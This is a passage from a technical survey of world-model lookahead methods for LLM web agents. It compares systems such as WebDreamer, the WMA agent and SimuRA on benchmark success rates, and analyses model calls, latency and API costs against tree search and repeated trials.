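The researchers trained the world model in only about three GPU hours, using the same websites on which they tested it but different instructions. Their results on Mind2Web suggest that this overlap matters a great deal. Adding the WMA method to a GPT-3.5 agent raised its success rate from 15.3% to 25.4% on new tasks from websites in the training data, but only from 6.2% to 8.5% on unfamiliar websites and from 9.5% to 10.1% in unfamiliar subject areas.

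The world model's input also affects performance. On Mind2Web tasks from familiar websites, a two-billion-parameter model reached 23.7% with text alone and 36.7% when it also received the screenshot. With screenshots, it beat the text-only model four times its size.

### WebDreamer and Dreamer-7B

Gu and colleagues released WebDreamer, the lookahead agent whose three-level scores appeared in the blanket example, a month after the WMA agent. It works from screenshots, and its basic form uses GPT-4o for every role, with no training.

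Like the WMA agent, WebDreamer starts by sampling possible actions. In a refinement step, GPT-4o then discards those that are very unlikely to help. The prompt instructs it to keep any action that could be useful later rather than pick the best one, but allows it to keep only one if that action is clearly right. The number of predictions per step therefore varies with how many sensible actions the page offers.

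GPT-4o then describes the changes that each remaining action would cause and, in response to a further prompt, judges whether the predicted state completes the task or is on the right track. This prompt includes a warning that the predicted changes may not match the real website, and an instruction to treat an implausible prediction as a probable failure. This gives the scoring step some chance of catching a bad prediction, although the same model produced it. WebDreamer averages the scores over several predictions and several judgments for each action, then executes the highest-scoring action. In the main experiments it looks one step ahead, because predicting two or three steps worked less well.

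GPT-4o is slow and expensive to run several times per click, so Gu and colleagues also trained a small replacement, Dreamer-7B. To collect training examples, they used a program that started from pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and clicked, hovered, typed and selected at random, favoring elements that had just appeared. It gathered about 3.1 million interactions, 84% of them clicks, from 1.2 million web addresses. A larger model, Qwen2-VL-72B, then described what had changed between the screenshots taken before and after each action.

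Dreamer-7B learned to write the same description from the "before" screenshot alone. Unlike the WMA world model, it doesn't take the user's instruction as input. Including the goal can focus a model's predictions on the relevant changes, but it may also bias them towards the result the user wants.

Gu and colleagues ran WebDreamer with several world models and kept the rest of the agent the same. The table gives the share of tasks the agent solved with each model, on 233 tasks from VisualWebArena, 100 from Online-Mind2Web and 104 from Mind2Web-Live.

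| World model | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (reactive agent) | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, without extra training | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, without extra training | 21.0% | 31.0% | 18.3% |
| Dreamer-7B | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |

Dreamer-7B started out as Qwen2-VL-7B, and the extra training added between 4 and 5 points on each benchmark. It also did better than the 72-billion-parameter model that wrote the descriptions it was trained on. This is less surprising given that the larger model could see the result when it wrote those descriptions, but had to predict it when used as a world model.

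The differences between the world models are small, often four or five tasks, but they are in the same direction on all three benchmarks. Without the extra training, the 7B model gave the agent no advantage on two of the benchmarks.

Training on the sites where the agent will work helped a little more. Gu and colleagues trained Dreamer-7B on another 25,000 examples from each VisualWebArena site, and success rose from 21.9% to 23.2%, about the same as with GPT-4o. The classifieds and shopping sites accounted for all of the gain, while success on the forum did not change, probably because its pages are dense with text and clicks there have few clear effects.

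### Does the prediction itself help?

Unlike a reactive agent, a lookahead agent considers several actions, predicts their results, and uses a value function. Any of the three could explain a higher score, so the useful experiments remove only the prediction.

Chae and colleagues tested three variants on 200 WebArena tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent model. In the first, the value function scored each action without a predicted result. In the second, GPT-4o-mini predicted the results after seeing two examples in its prompt, with no training. In the third, they trained the world model to write out the whole next page.

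| Version | Shop (50 tasks) | GitLab (50) | Map (100) | All 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No predicted results | 28% | 6% | 19% | 18.0% |
| Untrained world model | 30% | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Trained to predict whole pages | 22% | 6% | 15% | 14.5% |
| Full method | 32% | 14% | 21% | 22.0% |

The full method did best on every site, but it solved only eight more of the 200 tasks than scoring without predictions, which could easily be luck. The drop to 14.5% with whole-page predictions is 15 tasks, which is harder to attribute to chance. Taken at face value, the results suggest that a mediocre world model is no better than none, and that a poor one is worse because the value function ranks actions by results that won't happen.

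Gu and colleagues ran a similar test on VisualWebArena's shopping tasks. They removed the predictions and had GPT-4o score the candidate actions directly, which is known as reranking. Reranking did slightly better than the reactive agent but fell well short of the full WebDreamer. Removing the refinement step also lowered success, because the agent then had to compare irrelevant actions when the right one was already clear.

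The gain could also come from the extra text, since an agent that writes a paragraph about the consequences of a click has reasoned about it for longer, and language models often do better when they reason at length. *WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a version of this criticism, describing the WMA agent and WebDreamer as closer to sophisticated chain-of-thought reasoning than to real multi-step simulation. The WMA table gives some evidence against this explanation, because the untrained model also wrote out its predictions and the agent gained nothing from them. A direct test would give the reactive agent an equal amount of text to think in, but none of these experiments did so.

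Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*, reran WebDreamer with more recent models and got mixed results. With Qwen3-VL-Plus, WebDreamer solved 22.7% of the 233 VisualWebArena tasks, the same as ReAct, a reactive method that writes out its reasoning before each action. On the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks, WebDreamer solved 14.7% and ReAct 12.7%. The gap was much wider with GLM-4.5v on the 56 classifieds tasks, where WebDreamer solved 33.9% and ReAct 21.4%. So the six-point gain that Gu and colleagues measured with GPT-4o on VisualWebArena doesn't necessarily hold for other models.

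### Correcting an action

An agent that ranks its candidates has to execute one of them, even if they are all bad. If the model in the blanket shop proposes only "Buy now" and "Add to cart", the agent can't click the category link, however well it ranks them. The agent could instead read the prediction, notice the problem and propose something else.

Chae and colleagues tried a simple version of this on WebArena's map tasks. The agent proposed one action, the world model predicted the result, and the agent used the prediction to revise the action. This solved 13.4% of the tasks, against 11.6% for the agent without a world model and 22.3% for the usual ranking of three candidates. The agent revised its action only once and executed the revised action without comparing it with any alternative.

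WAC, built by Shen and colleagues, has a more thorough correction loop. It first decides whether the agent needs advice on the current page. If so, the world model suggests what to do next, and the agent's model turns the suggestion into concrete actions. The world model then predicts the result of each action, and a judge model gives each prediction a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 with a written reason. If an action reaches a preset score, the agent executes it. Otherwise the agent's model receives the low-scoring actions and the judge's reasons, and proposes new actions. The loop keeps the best candidates from earlier rounds. If no action reaches the preset score within a fixed number of rounds, the agent executes the highest-scoring one.

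In the blanket shop, a judge given the prediction "this places an order for $24.99" could flag that the agent hasn't compared prices yet, and the next proposed action might be to click the category link.

WAC solved 24.5% of the VisualWebArena tasks, compared with 22.7% for both WebDreamer and ReAct. On Online-Mind2Web it solved 16.0%, compared with 14.7% for WebDreamer. Each lead is about four tasks. Shen and colleagues also added the parts of WAC to WebDreamer one at a time on the 56 classifieds tasks. Success rose from 32.1% to 33.9% with the correction loop and then to 35.7% with the advice, a gain of one task at each step. The evidence supports little beyond the claim that correction did no harm.

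WAC again solved 35.7% of the classifieds tasks when it started from a single proposed action and relied on the correction loop to fix it. If this result holds up, skipping most of the sampling could save compute, because the agent would need far fewer model calls on pages where its first proposed action is good.

### Simulating plans instead of clicks

A single click can be hard to predict because its purpose is unclear. An agent may click on a flight to see the price or to book. *SimuRA* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the world model simulate plan steps written in plain language, such as "explore the website", which may take several clicks.

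SimuRA first summarizes the current page, which removes advertisements and other clutter, and adds the summary to a record of earlier pages and plans. A model proposes 20 next steps and groups those that mean the same thing. For each group, the world model predicts the summary of the next page, and a critic model rates that prediction 20 times. A separate model then uses the actual page to turn the highest-rated step into a click or typing.

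Deng and colleagues compared SimuRA with a version that followed the first step its model proposed. Both used GPT-4o in late 2024.

| Tasks | First proposed step | With world model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FlightQA: 90 flight searches with three to eight conditions, on live websites | 14.4% | 32.2% |
| FanOutQA: 100 questions that need facts from several web pages | 20.2% | 29.8% |
| WebArena: 100 tasks | 19.0% | 23.0% |

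The gain on the flight searches is larger than any of WebDreamer's, and the other two are in the same range as WebDreamer's. The first two gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Much of the improvement on the flight searches came from the agent getting stuck less often. The share of runs that ended because it kept repeating an action fell from 44.4% to 18.9%.

But the version with the world model chose among 20 proposals, while the other version had no choice to make. Without a third version that ranks the proposals directly, as in the tests on the WMA agent and WebDreamer, we can't tell how much of the gain came from prediction. A vote among the 20 proposals might have closed part of the gap.

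Deng and colleagues also let OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini choose the next step without a world model. The two models solved 1.1% and 3.3% of the flight searches, respectively. SimuRA was evidently sensitive to how well a model fitted its prompts, because it got worse on FanOutQA when the researchers swapped in newer versions of GPT-4o with the same prompts. The reasoning models may have suffered from the same mismatch, so I would not treat their low scores as strong evidence that long reasoning can't replace simulation. SimuRA is also slower than a reactive agent.

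### What later world models predict

The WMA agent and WebDreamer need only enough detail to compare a few actions, so a short description of the change is sensible output for their world models. A world model that has to stand in for the website must produce a page with numbered elements, because an agent can't click on a description such as "a list of blankets with a sorting menu".

WebEvolver, the system by Fang and colleagues, therefore predicts the whole accessibility tree of the next page. Its world model is a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on the agent's own browsing. It generates reasoning about what the action will do before it generates the page. The world model serves two purposes. The first is close to Sutton's. The agent practises on invented websites for up to seven steps at a time, and the successful runs become training data. Adding this practice raised success on WebVoyager,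 a benchmark of tasks on live websites, from 38.7% to 42.5%. Invented details do little harm here, because the agent can learn how to act on a page even if the page doesn't exist.

Using the same world model to look one page ahead raised success from 42.5% to 46.2%, compared with 44.6% when GPT-4o described the changes, as in WebDreamer. This is surprising because whole-page prediction had hurt the WMA agent. The likely reasons are that this world model has almost nine times as many parameters as WMA's and writes out its reasoning first, but Fang and colleagues did not test short descriptions from the same trained model.

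*WebATLAS* (Cheng, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses recorded results instead of generating pages. Before the agent starts work, explorer programs browse the website and record which page each action leads to. When the agent later considers a click, it looks up the recorded result, or gets a generic placeholder if the explorers never tried that click. This removes the risk of an invented result on any page that hasn't changed since the exploration. However, the explorers have to be run on the site first, and in a live shop they would have to avoid placing orders.

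On the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, the basic agent with Claude Sonnet 4 solved 47.9%. This fell to 44.8% when the agent received the recorded pages in full, and rose to 57.4% when it received short summaries of what had changed and which new actions were available. The WMA experiments showed the same pattern, but here the full pages were real, so wrong predictions can't explain it. The agent made worse use of long pages than of short summaries. The complete system, which also has a planner and searches several recorded steps ahead, solved 63.0%. Cheng and colleagues added the search together with the planner and the map, so the search's own contribution is unknown.

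The largest effort so far is the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026), which consists of two world models with 35 and 397 billion parameters. They cover seven kinds of environment: terminals, software projects, web search, websites, Android phones, desktop computers and tools that programs call directly. The team trained them on more than ten million recorded interactions in three stages. The models first learned from the raw records, then learned to reason step by step about what would happen next, and finally received rewards for accurate predictions.

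They predict the full text that the environment would return. In one example, an agent runs a Python script and the world model writes an out-of-memory error message. In another, the agent taps "Buy Now" in a phone app and the model produces a checkout screen. Many shops work that way, but the prediction would be wrong for the blanket shop.

The Qwen Team uses these models mainly to train agents. It does not present them as a cheaper way to choose actions, and in one heading it describes them as "Not for Cost Reduction". Agents practise in thousands of simulated environments, including ones that would be impossible to run or dangerous to experiment in. The researchers can also introduce problems, such as a disk that fills up halfway through an installation. In a second use, they train a model first to predict environments and then to act, which raised its results on seven agent benchmarks.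 This agent looks ahead within its own reasoning, without calling a separate world model.

In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) question whether a world model should predict the environment's response at all. They argue that search results and test outputs depend on details no model can know, and that the agent will see the real response a moment later anyway. They think long tasks more often fail because the agent holds on to a wrong assumption or an outdated plan. Before the agent acts, their model reads the agent's reasoning and proposed action and predicts only whether the step is critical, exploratory or noisy (useless or misleading). It lets critical and exploratory steps through and rewrites noisy ones, including the reasoning behind them, so that the mistakes don't stay in the agent's history.

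A strong model labeled the training data with access to each complete successful run, while the world model had to predict the labels from the information available to the agent at the time. On 3,000 test decisions, the world model scored 70.5% on a measure that weighs the three labels equally, so it still mislabels many steps. The best general-purpose model scored 59.9%.

Sun and colleagues tested it on six benchmarks for search, terminal work and programming. They compared it with a reactive agent, with picking the best of three proposed actions at each step, and with picking the best of three complete runs. It beat the strongest of these by an average of 6.7 points for an agent with 4 billion parameters, 5.2 points for one with 9 billion and 3.2 points for one with 35 billion. The world model itself has 35 billion parameters, so the smaller agents probably gained in part because a larger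 model wrote some of their actions.

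## Counting model calls, money and time

A lookahead agent that proposes three clicks, predicts the result of each and scores each prediction makes seven model calls before it acts on the site, while a reactive agent makes one. Whether seven is a lot depends on the alternative, so it helps to write the calls and seconds for all four methods in the same symbols.

### Calls and seconds

Suppose a task takes $n$ steps. An agent needs $P$ seconds to propose actions, $W$ to predict the result of one action with a world model, $S$ to score one page or prediction, $X$ to execute one action on the site, and $R$ to restore an earlier page. A lookahead agent compares $k$ candidates at each step. A tree search agent expands $c$ pages across all its searches in the task. An agent that uses repeated trials runs the task $N$ times.

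| Method | Model calls | Time, one thing after another | Time, with parallel work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactive agent | $n$ | $n(P+X)$ | the same |
| Lookahead, one step ahead | $n(1+2k)$ | $n(P+kW+kS+X)$ | $n(P+W+S+X)$ |
| Tree search | $2c$ | $c(P+S+X+R)$ | shorter only with copies of the site |
| Repeated trials | $N(n+1)$ | $N(n(P+X)+S)$ | $n(P+X)+S$, with $N$ copies |

A lookahead agent can always request its predictions at the same time, because none of them depends on another. Real clicks in the same shop affect each other. If one click puts a blanket in the cart, the blanket is still there for the next click. To try both clicks at once, a tree-search agent needs two copies of the shop, which a researcher can set up but a customer can't.

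The tree-search row assumes that the search executes an action only when it reaches that action on its list. Koh and colleagues describe a search that executes all proposed actions at every expansion, which multiplies $X+R$ by the number of actions. $R$ is an average because a search that continues from its current page has nothing to restore.

Published counts also depend on how the agent scores predictions. In *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the planner proposes K actions in one call, the world model makes K predictions as a batch, and the planner picks an action after reading all the predictions together. That makes K + 2 calls per step. At K = 5 this is seven calls, compared with one for a reactive agent, and scoring the five predictions separately would bring the total to 11. The seven calls need not take seven times as much money or time, because five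 of them go to a world model with seven or eight billion parameters and run together. The agent therefore waits for roughly three calls in a row.

A longer horizon adds waiting time that extra hardware can't remove, because the agent needs the first predicted page before it can propose a second action. With a horizon of $H$ steps and one follow-up action per predicted page, each real step takes $1+2kH$ calls and at least $H(P+W)+S+X$ seconds.

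Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MobileDreamer*, timed a similar design on Android phone tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, running all predictions at the same depth in parallel. A step took 10.2 seconds without lookahead and 12.3 with one prediction. Following a single action two steps ahead took 15.8 seconds, and three steps ahead took 19.5. At a depth of two, considering five actions per page instead of one raised the time only from 15.8 to 21.0 seconds. This fits the formulas, in which each extra step of depth adds time but extra width adds little if the predictions run in parallel.

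Lookahead can also reduce the number of steps in a task. On 64 tasks that the agent solved in both conditions, it needed 8.7 steps with lookahead and 10.8 without. The best setting (depth two, three actions per page) takes 19.4 seconds per step, so the whole task would take about 169 seconds with lookahead instead of 110. The agent therefore takes about 1.5 times as long per task, compared with 1.9 times as long per step.

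Lookahead slows an agent by a much larger factor when the reactive agent is fast. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran an open model on two of their own graphics cards and measured 0.51 seconds per step for a reactive agent and 6.72 seconds for lookahead with up to eight candidates. They tested on text-based simulations of household tasks and science experiments, where lookahead can't save time by avoiding a slow website.

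### An illustrative task

The following numbers are assumptions, chosen to be easy to check. A task takes five steps. Proposing takes 6 seconds, predicting 4, scoring 3 and executing 2. The lookahead agent compares three candidates. Restoring a page takes 9 seconds, for example 3 for a reset and 6 for repeating three earlier actions. Tree search runs two searches of ten expansions each, and the last method runs five trials.

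I estimate the cost of each call from the Qwen3.5-27B prices quoted earlier ($0.195 per million input tokens, $1.56 per million output tokens). I assume that each call reads a page of 4,000 tokens, about the average length of an accessibility tree in the data of Chae and colleagues. If a proposal adds 300 output tokens, it costs $0.00125, and if a prediction adds 100, it costs $0.00094. Koh and colleagues estimated that proposing an action cost about twice as much as scoring a page, because the proposal prompt also contained worked examples and a fuller description of the page. At that ratio, a score costs $0.00062.

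| Method | Calls | Time in sequence | Time in parallel | Bill per 1,000 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactive agent | 5 | 40 s | 40 s | $6 |
| Lookahead | 35 | 145 s | 75 s | $30 |
| Tree search | 40 | 400 s | not assumed | $37 |
| Five trials | 30 | 215 s | 43 s | $34 |

If restoring were free, the tree search would take 220 seconds. If it executed all three candidates at every expansion, it would take 840.

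The bills for lookahead and tree search are close here because each proposal is a single output. Koh et al. and Chae et al. both sample 20 outputs per proposal, which costs about $0.0101 if the provider charges once for the shared input. Lookahead makes five proposals per task and tree search makes 20, so their bills rise to about $74 and $215 per 1,000 tasks. With this much sampling, the bill depends more on the number of proposals than on the number of predictions.

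### When lookahead is faster

With predictions in parallel, lookahead is faster than tree search if

$$n(P+W+S+X) < c(P+S+X+R).$$

Writing $r = c/n$ for the number of pages the search expands per step of the task, this becomes

$$W < (r-1)(P+S+X) + rR.$$

Lookahead is faster when one prediction takes less time than the search spends on extra expansions and restoring pages combined. In the example, $r$ is 4, so the search spends $3 \times 11 = 33$ seconds on extra expansions and $4 \times 9 = 36$ seconds restoring pages, or 69 seconds in total. A prediction takes 4 seconds, so lookahead would still be faster if predictions were many times slower.

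Tree search is faster than lookahead if it rarely backtracks. Lookahead takes 75 seconds, so at 20 seconds per expansion the search would have to finish within three expansions, or within six if restoring were instant. A five-step task takes about five expansions even when the search goes straight to the goal, so with instant restoring there would be room for roughly one wrong turn. If the predictions have to run one after another, lookahead takes 145 seconds and the search can use up to seven expansions, or 13 with instant restoring.

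Fast copies of the environment change this result more than fast restoring does. If the agent can clone the shop at each step, it can press a different button in each of three clones, score the resulting pages and continue in the best clone. This step takes $P+X+S$ plus the cloning time, while a lookahead step takes $P+X+S+W$, so prediction saves time only if it takes less time than cloning. With clones ready in one second, trying all three clicks takes 12 seconds per step and lookahead takes 15, and the real pages contain no prediction errors. If the agent then has to repeat the chosen click on the original site, its step takes 14 seconds, nearly as long as a lookahead step.

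Five parallel trials take 43 seconds, which is faster than either lookahead or the tree search and only 3 seconds slower than a single reactive run. More trials don't take longer if there are enough copies of the site, but they cost more. A sixth trial raises the cost from $34 to $41 per 1,000 tasks, more than either lookahead or the tree search. Plain repetition is therefore worth considering first when time is short, tokens are cheap, enough copies of the site are available, and the judge can recognize a good run.

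### Same method, different bill

A difference in API costs between two agents can reflect how the researchers set them up more than how the agents choose actions. Chae and colleagues attribute the higher API cost of tree search to its use of screenshots, whereas their own agent read text. Koh and colleagues' value function received screenshots of the whole path so far, so each score cost more as the search went deeper. The same search using only text would have been cheaper. The extra cost of using images also varies by model, and it was small for GPT-5.1 on WorkArena.

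The length of a prediction matters more at these prices because output costs eight times as much as input. Having a world model write out the whole next page of 4,000 tokens costs $0.0070 per prediction, 7.5 times as much as having it write a 100-token description. It also takes longer, since the model generates its output token by token.

Caching makes lookahead cheaper because all the predictions for one step begin with the same page and differ only in the action at the end. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, an assumed but plausible discount, the input for three predictions costs 60% less than it would without caching. The discount may not apply if all three requests are sent at the same time, before the provider has processed the shared text, so an agent may have to wait longer to get the lowest price.

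*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) distinguishes three measures of cost. Actual cost is calculated with separate prices for uncached input, cached input and output, with reasoning counted as output. The second measure leaves out the caching discount. The third uses the same price per token for every model, which is how most earlier work reported savings. A method that saves tokens may save little money if most of those tokens were cached.

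An agent can also store the predictions themselves. In *GATS* (2026), a planner that calls a language model for every imagined state makes about search budget × horizon calls per step. The GATS planner first looks for a known rule, then for statistics from earlier executions of the same action, and calls the language model only if both fail. It saves the model's answer, so it needs only one call for each distinct prediction. In the blanket shop, this would work well for menu links but would be riskier for the cart, whose contents change between visits.

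Self-hosting a small world model replaces part of the API bill with rent for a graphics card. Chae and colleagues ran their trained models on their own hardware, so their agent's API bill would not include the predictions. In the example, 15 hosted predictions per task cost about $14 per 1,000 tasks. If a suitable card rents for $0.50 an hour (an assumption) and serves one agent for the full 75 seconds of each task, the rent is about $10 per 1,000 tasks, most of it for time when the card is idle. If ten agents shared the card, the rent would fall to about $1 per 1,000 tasks.

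### Repaying the training

Training a world model is a one-off expense, and the number of tasks that repays it is

$$\text{tasks} = \frac{\text{cost of data and training}}{\text{saving per task}}.$$

Chae and colleagues report using about three GPU hours to train both the world model and the value function for two passes through the data on eight RTX 4090 cards. At $0.50 per GPU hour, that costs $1.50. If they meant three hours on each of the eight cards, it costs $12.

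The data probably cost more than the training. Each of the 14,200 transitions needed at least one language-model call to choose the action and another to describe the change. At the example's prices, those calls would cost about $31. Data and training together would cost between $33 and $43, excluding the researchers' time and the discarded duplicates.

In the example, lookahead saves $0.0078 per task over tree search, so the training pays for itself after about 4,200 to 5,500 tasks. The saving grows quickly with the price of the agent's own model. If a frontier model at ten times the price makes the proposals, and also scores the pages in the tree search, while the lookahead agent's trained models still predict and score at the old price, the saving is about $0.29 per task. The training then pays for itself after 110 to 150 tasks.

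The cost of more elaborate training takes longer to recover. Huang and colleagues improved an existing world model with reinforcement learning, which took about two days on eight A100 GPUs, or 384 GPU hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $768, which would take about 2,700 tasks to recover at the larger saving. A major redesign of the website may restart that count if the model's predictions no longer match the pages.

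All of this assumes that the agent would otherwise use tree search. If it would otherwise act reactively, lookahead costs about $23 more per 1,000 tasks, so it never saves money to offset the cost of training. The extra cost is justified only if lookahead solves more tasks.

### Cost per solved task

The cost per solved task is an agent's total spending, including on failed tasks, divided by the number of tasks it solved. The two agent programs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard that used Claude Sonnet 4 were SeeAct, at $2.24 per solved task, and Browser-Use, at $13.14.

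Failed runs often cost more than successful ones, because an agent that is stuck keeps going until it reaches a limit. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) uses the energy of a successful run as the unit. If a run succeeds with probability $p$, and a failed run uses $\varepsilon$ times the energy of a successful one, the expected cost of a solved task is

$$1 + \varepsilon\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

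If failed and successful runs use the same resources and half of all runs succeed, each solved task uses as much as two runs. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), the median failed run read 181,806 input tokens and the median completed run 81,510, so $\varepsilon$ is about 2.2. At a 50% success rate, each solved task then uses as many input tokens as 3.2 successful runs. The ratio depends on the resource measured. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), failed runs cost 1.27 times as much money as successful ones and took 4.07 times as long. A cheap model that fails more often can therefore require more money, and especially more time, per solved task.

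The formula and the usual calculation of pass@k both assume that every task is equally hard. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) shows that, under this assumption, a second independent run reduces the logarithm of the failure rate by as much per dollar as the first. If each run has a 50% chance of success, two runs solve 75% of the tasks and four solve 94%.

*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) shows that retries can cost more per solved task than the average success rate suggests. Suppose half the tasks have a 90% chance of success on each attempt and the other half have a 10% chance. The average is 50%, but nine out of ten tasks that fail the first attempt are hard ones. A second attempt therefore raises the share of solved tasks only to 59%, and four attempts raise it to about 67%. If each attempt costs $1 and the agent stops at the first success, allowing a second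 attempt raises the average cost per solved task from $2 to $2.54, and the additional solved tasks cost $5.56 each. If every task had a 50% chance, both costs would be $2.

Huang then replayed recorded runs of a coding agent with GPT-5 on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, with four runs per problem. Allowing up to four attempts raised the share of solved problems from 59.7% to 70.0%, and the cost per solved problem from $0.70 to $1.32. Each additional problem solved cost about $3.02 on the second attempt, $6.96 on the third and $10.14 on the fourth. The replay also assumes that the agent learns when it has succeeded. Without that signal, it would pay for all four attempts on every problem.

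The average hides these prices because it consists mostly of cheap early successes. The same happens in the leaderboard example, where Browser-Use solved more tasks than SeeAct but spent an extra $133 for each additional task solved, about ten times its average.

The cost ranking also depends on whether a single success counts as solving a task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), 18 models attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, but only the third-lowest cost per task solved in all 20 attempts. GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth on the first measure and second on the other.

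A better way to choose between methods is to divide the extra money by the extra tasks solved. If lookahead solves five more tasks per hundred than the reactive agent in the example and costs about $2.34 more per hundred tasks, each additional success costs $0.47. An additional success from another trial may cost much more if the trials keep failing on the same tasks. If a solved task is worth $2 to the user, lookahead gains about $0.077 per task over the reactive agent and recovers the $33 spent on data and training after roughly 430 tasks.

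## Measured comparisons of cost, time and success

By the formulas above, lookahead should be much faster than tree search whenever the search has to restore pages often. Two teams measured the difference in late 2024: Chae and colleagues timed the WMA agent on WebArena, and Gu and colleagues timed WebDreamer on VisualWebArena. Both teams used GPT-4o to propose actions and compared their agents with the tree search that Koh and colleagues had released a few months earlier. The best-known figures for lookahead (5.3 times faster, 6.8 times cheaper, and 4 to 5 times faster) come from these two experiments.

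### The WMA agent against tree search

| | Tree search | WMA agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks solved by its starting agent | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Tasks solved by the full method | 19.2% | 16.6% |
| Time per task | 748.3 s | 140.3 s |
| API cost, with the WMA agent's as 1 | 6.8 | 1 |

Tree search solved about 21 more of the 812 tasks than lookahead with a learned world model, but it took twelve and a half minutes per task instead of two minutes and twenty seconds. Chae and colleagues attribute the extra time to exploring and backtracking on the real site.

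The tree-search column combines two runs. Chae and colleagues copied the 19.2% success rate from the earlier paper, but measured time and cost by running the search themselves on 10% of the WebArena tasks, about 81, because more would have cost too much. So the table doesn't show how many of the timed tasks the search solved. They also don't specify which tasks they picked, or whether they timed their own agent on the same ones. That could distort the ratio, since some sites are faster than others, and they mention elsewhere that the map tasks run quickly. But only a very lopsided sample would produce a fivefold gap, and Gu and colleagues found a similar ratio on another benchmark.

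Chae and colleagues ran the map tasks on the live OpenStreetMap site because the route-search button in WebArena's copy of the map did not work properly. Their agent solved 26.8% of these tasks and tree search solved 25.8%, but the tree search figure was copied from earlier results and may come from runs on the faulty map.

The difference in starting agents matters more. Both were GPT-4o agents with a limit of five actions, but tree search's agent solved 15.0% of tasks and lookahead's solved 12.8%, perhaps because of different prompts or inputs. This gap accounts for 2.2 of the 2.6 points separating the two methods. Chae and colleagues emphasize that lookahead improved its starting agent by 29.7% and tree search by only 28.0%, but lookahead's relative gain is larger only because its agent started lower. In absolute terms, lookahead added 3.8 points (about 31 tasks) and tree search 4.2 (about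 34), which I would call a tie.

The 3.8-point gain from lookahead is more credible because Chae and colleagues' plain baseline also sampled 20 actions at each step and executed the most common one. The gain is therefore in addition to whatever voting adds.

The gain varied widely across sites, at least when the agent used the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Success rose from 11.6% to 22.3% on the map tasks and from 3.1% to 8.7% on GitLab, but only from 18.8% to 19.3% in the shop. Chae and colleagues suspect that the shop returns too many different product lists for a world model to learn. An agent used mostly for shopping would therefore have gained almost nothing from the compute used for predictions.

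Dividing average time per task by success rate gives 845 seconds per solved task for the WMA agent and 3,897 for tree search, a ratio of 4.6. Tree search spent 608 more seconds per task and solved 2.6 more tasks per hundred, so each extra solved task took about six and a half more hours of running time. Chae and colleagues did not time the reactive agent, so the time lookahead adds compared with simply acting can't be calculated from their data.

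In 2024, two GPT-4 agents did better on this benchmark without lookahead or tree search, solving 35.5% and 35.8% of the tasks, according to Chae and colleagues. One reused routines from earlier tasks, and the other followed policies that people had written for the sites. Both were allowed 30 actions instead of five, but that was not the main reason for their higher success, because a plain GPT-4o agent with 30 actions solved only 13.1%.

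### Where the 6.8 comes from

The 6.8-fold cost difference almost certainly leaves out the cost of the simulation, because Chae and colleagues hosted their trained models themselves and compared the two agents only on API cost. The WMA agent's API cost therefore covers only GPT-4o's proposals, while the API cost of tree search also covers the page scores.

The omission is probably small, though. At the time of these experiments, GPT-4o cost $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If each of five proposals reads 4,000 tokens and samples 20 outputs of 300 tokens, as in the illustrative task, the API bill is about $0.55 per task. Renting two graphics cards at $0.50 an hour for the full 140 seconds adds $0.04, which would lower the ratio from 6.8 to a little over 6. With outputs a third as long, the ratio would be just under 6.

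The choice of inputs matters more. Chae and colleagues attribute the gap to the screenshots that tree search reads. In the illustrative task, where both agents read only text and sample 20 outputs per proposal, tree search costs about 2.9 times as much ($215 against $74 per 1,000 tasks). If that estimate is roughly right, simulating instead of exploring cuts the cost to about a third. The rest of the 6.8-fold gap comes from dropping screenshots and moving the scoring to a small model, both of which a tree-search agent could also do.

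WebDreamer's cost would be quite different because its basic form also uses GPT-4o for predictions and scoring, but Gu and colleagues report only actions and seconds, not money or tokens. They timed only the GPT-4o version, so their study doesn't show how much time Dreamer-7B would save.

### WebDreamer against tree search

Gu and colleagues ran all three methods on the same 233 tasks with the same model, which avoids most of the problems with the WMA comparison. The numbers of solved tasks in this table are calculated from their published percentages.

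| Site | | Reactive | WebDreamer | Tree search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifieds (56 tasks) | Solved | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| | Actions per task | 3.4 | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| | Seconds per task | 68.3 | 183.6 | 749.2 |
| Forum (63 tasks) | Solved | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| | Actions per task | 5.1 | 5.2 | 13.6 |
| | Seconds per task | 83.5 | 233.7 | 972.1 |
| Shop (114 tasks) | Solved | 22 | 30 | 33 |
| | Actions per task | 4.5 | 4.5 | 11.4 |
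| | Seconds per task | 87.7 | 179.4 | 785.7 |

In total, the reactive agent solved 41 tasks (17.6%), WebDreamer 54 (23.2%) and tree search 61 (26.2%). Gu and colleagues' main results table lists WebDreamer at 23.6%, which would be 55 tasks, but I use 54 because the site-by-site figures add up to that.

Gu and colleagues describe WebDreamer as 4 to 5 times more efficient than tree search, but it was 4.1, 4.2 and 4.4 times faster on the three sites, so "a little over four" is more accurate. Tree search was slower because it took about 2.5 times as many actions, and each action took about 1.7 times as long because the search also had to return to earlier pages.

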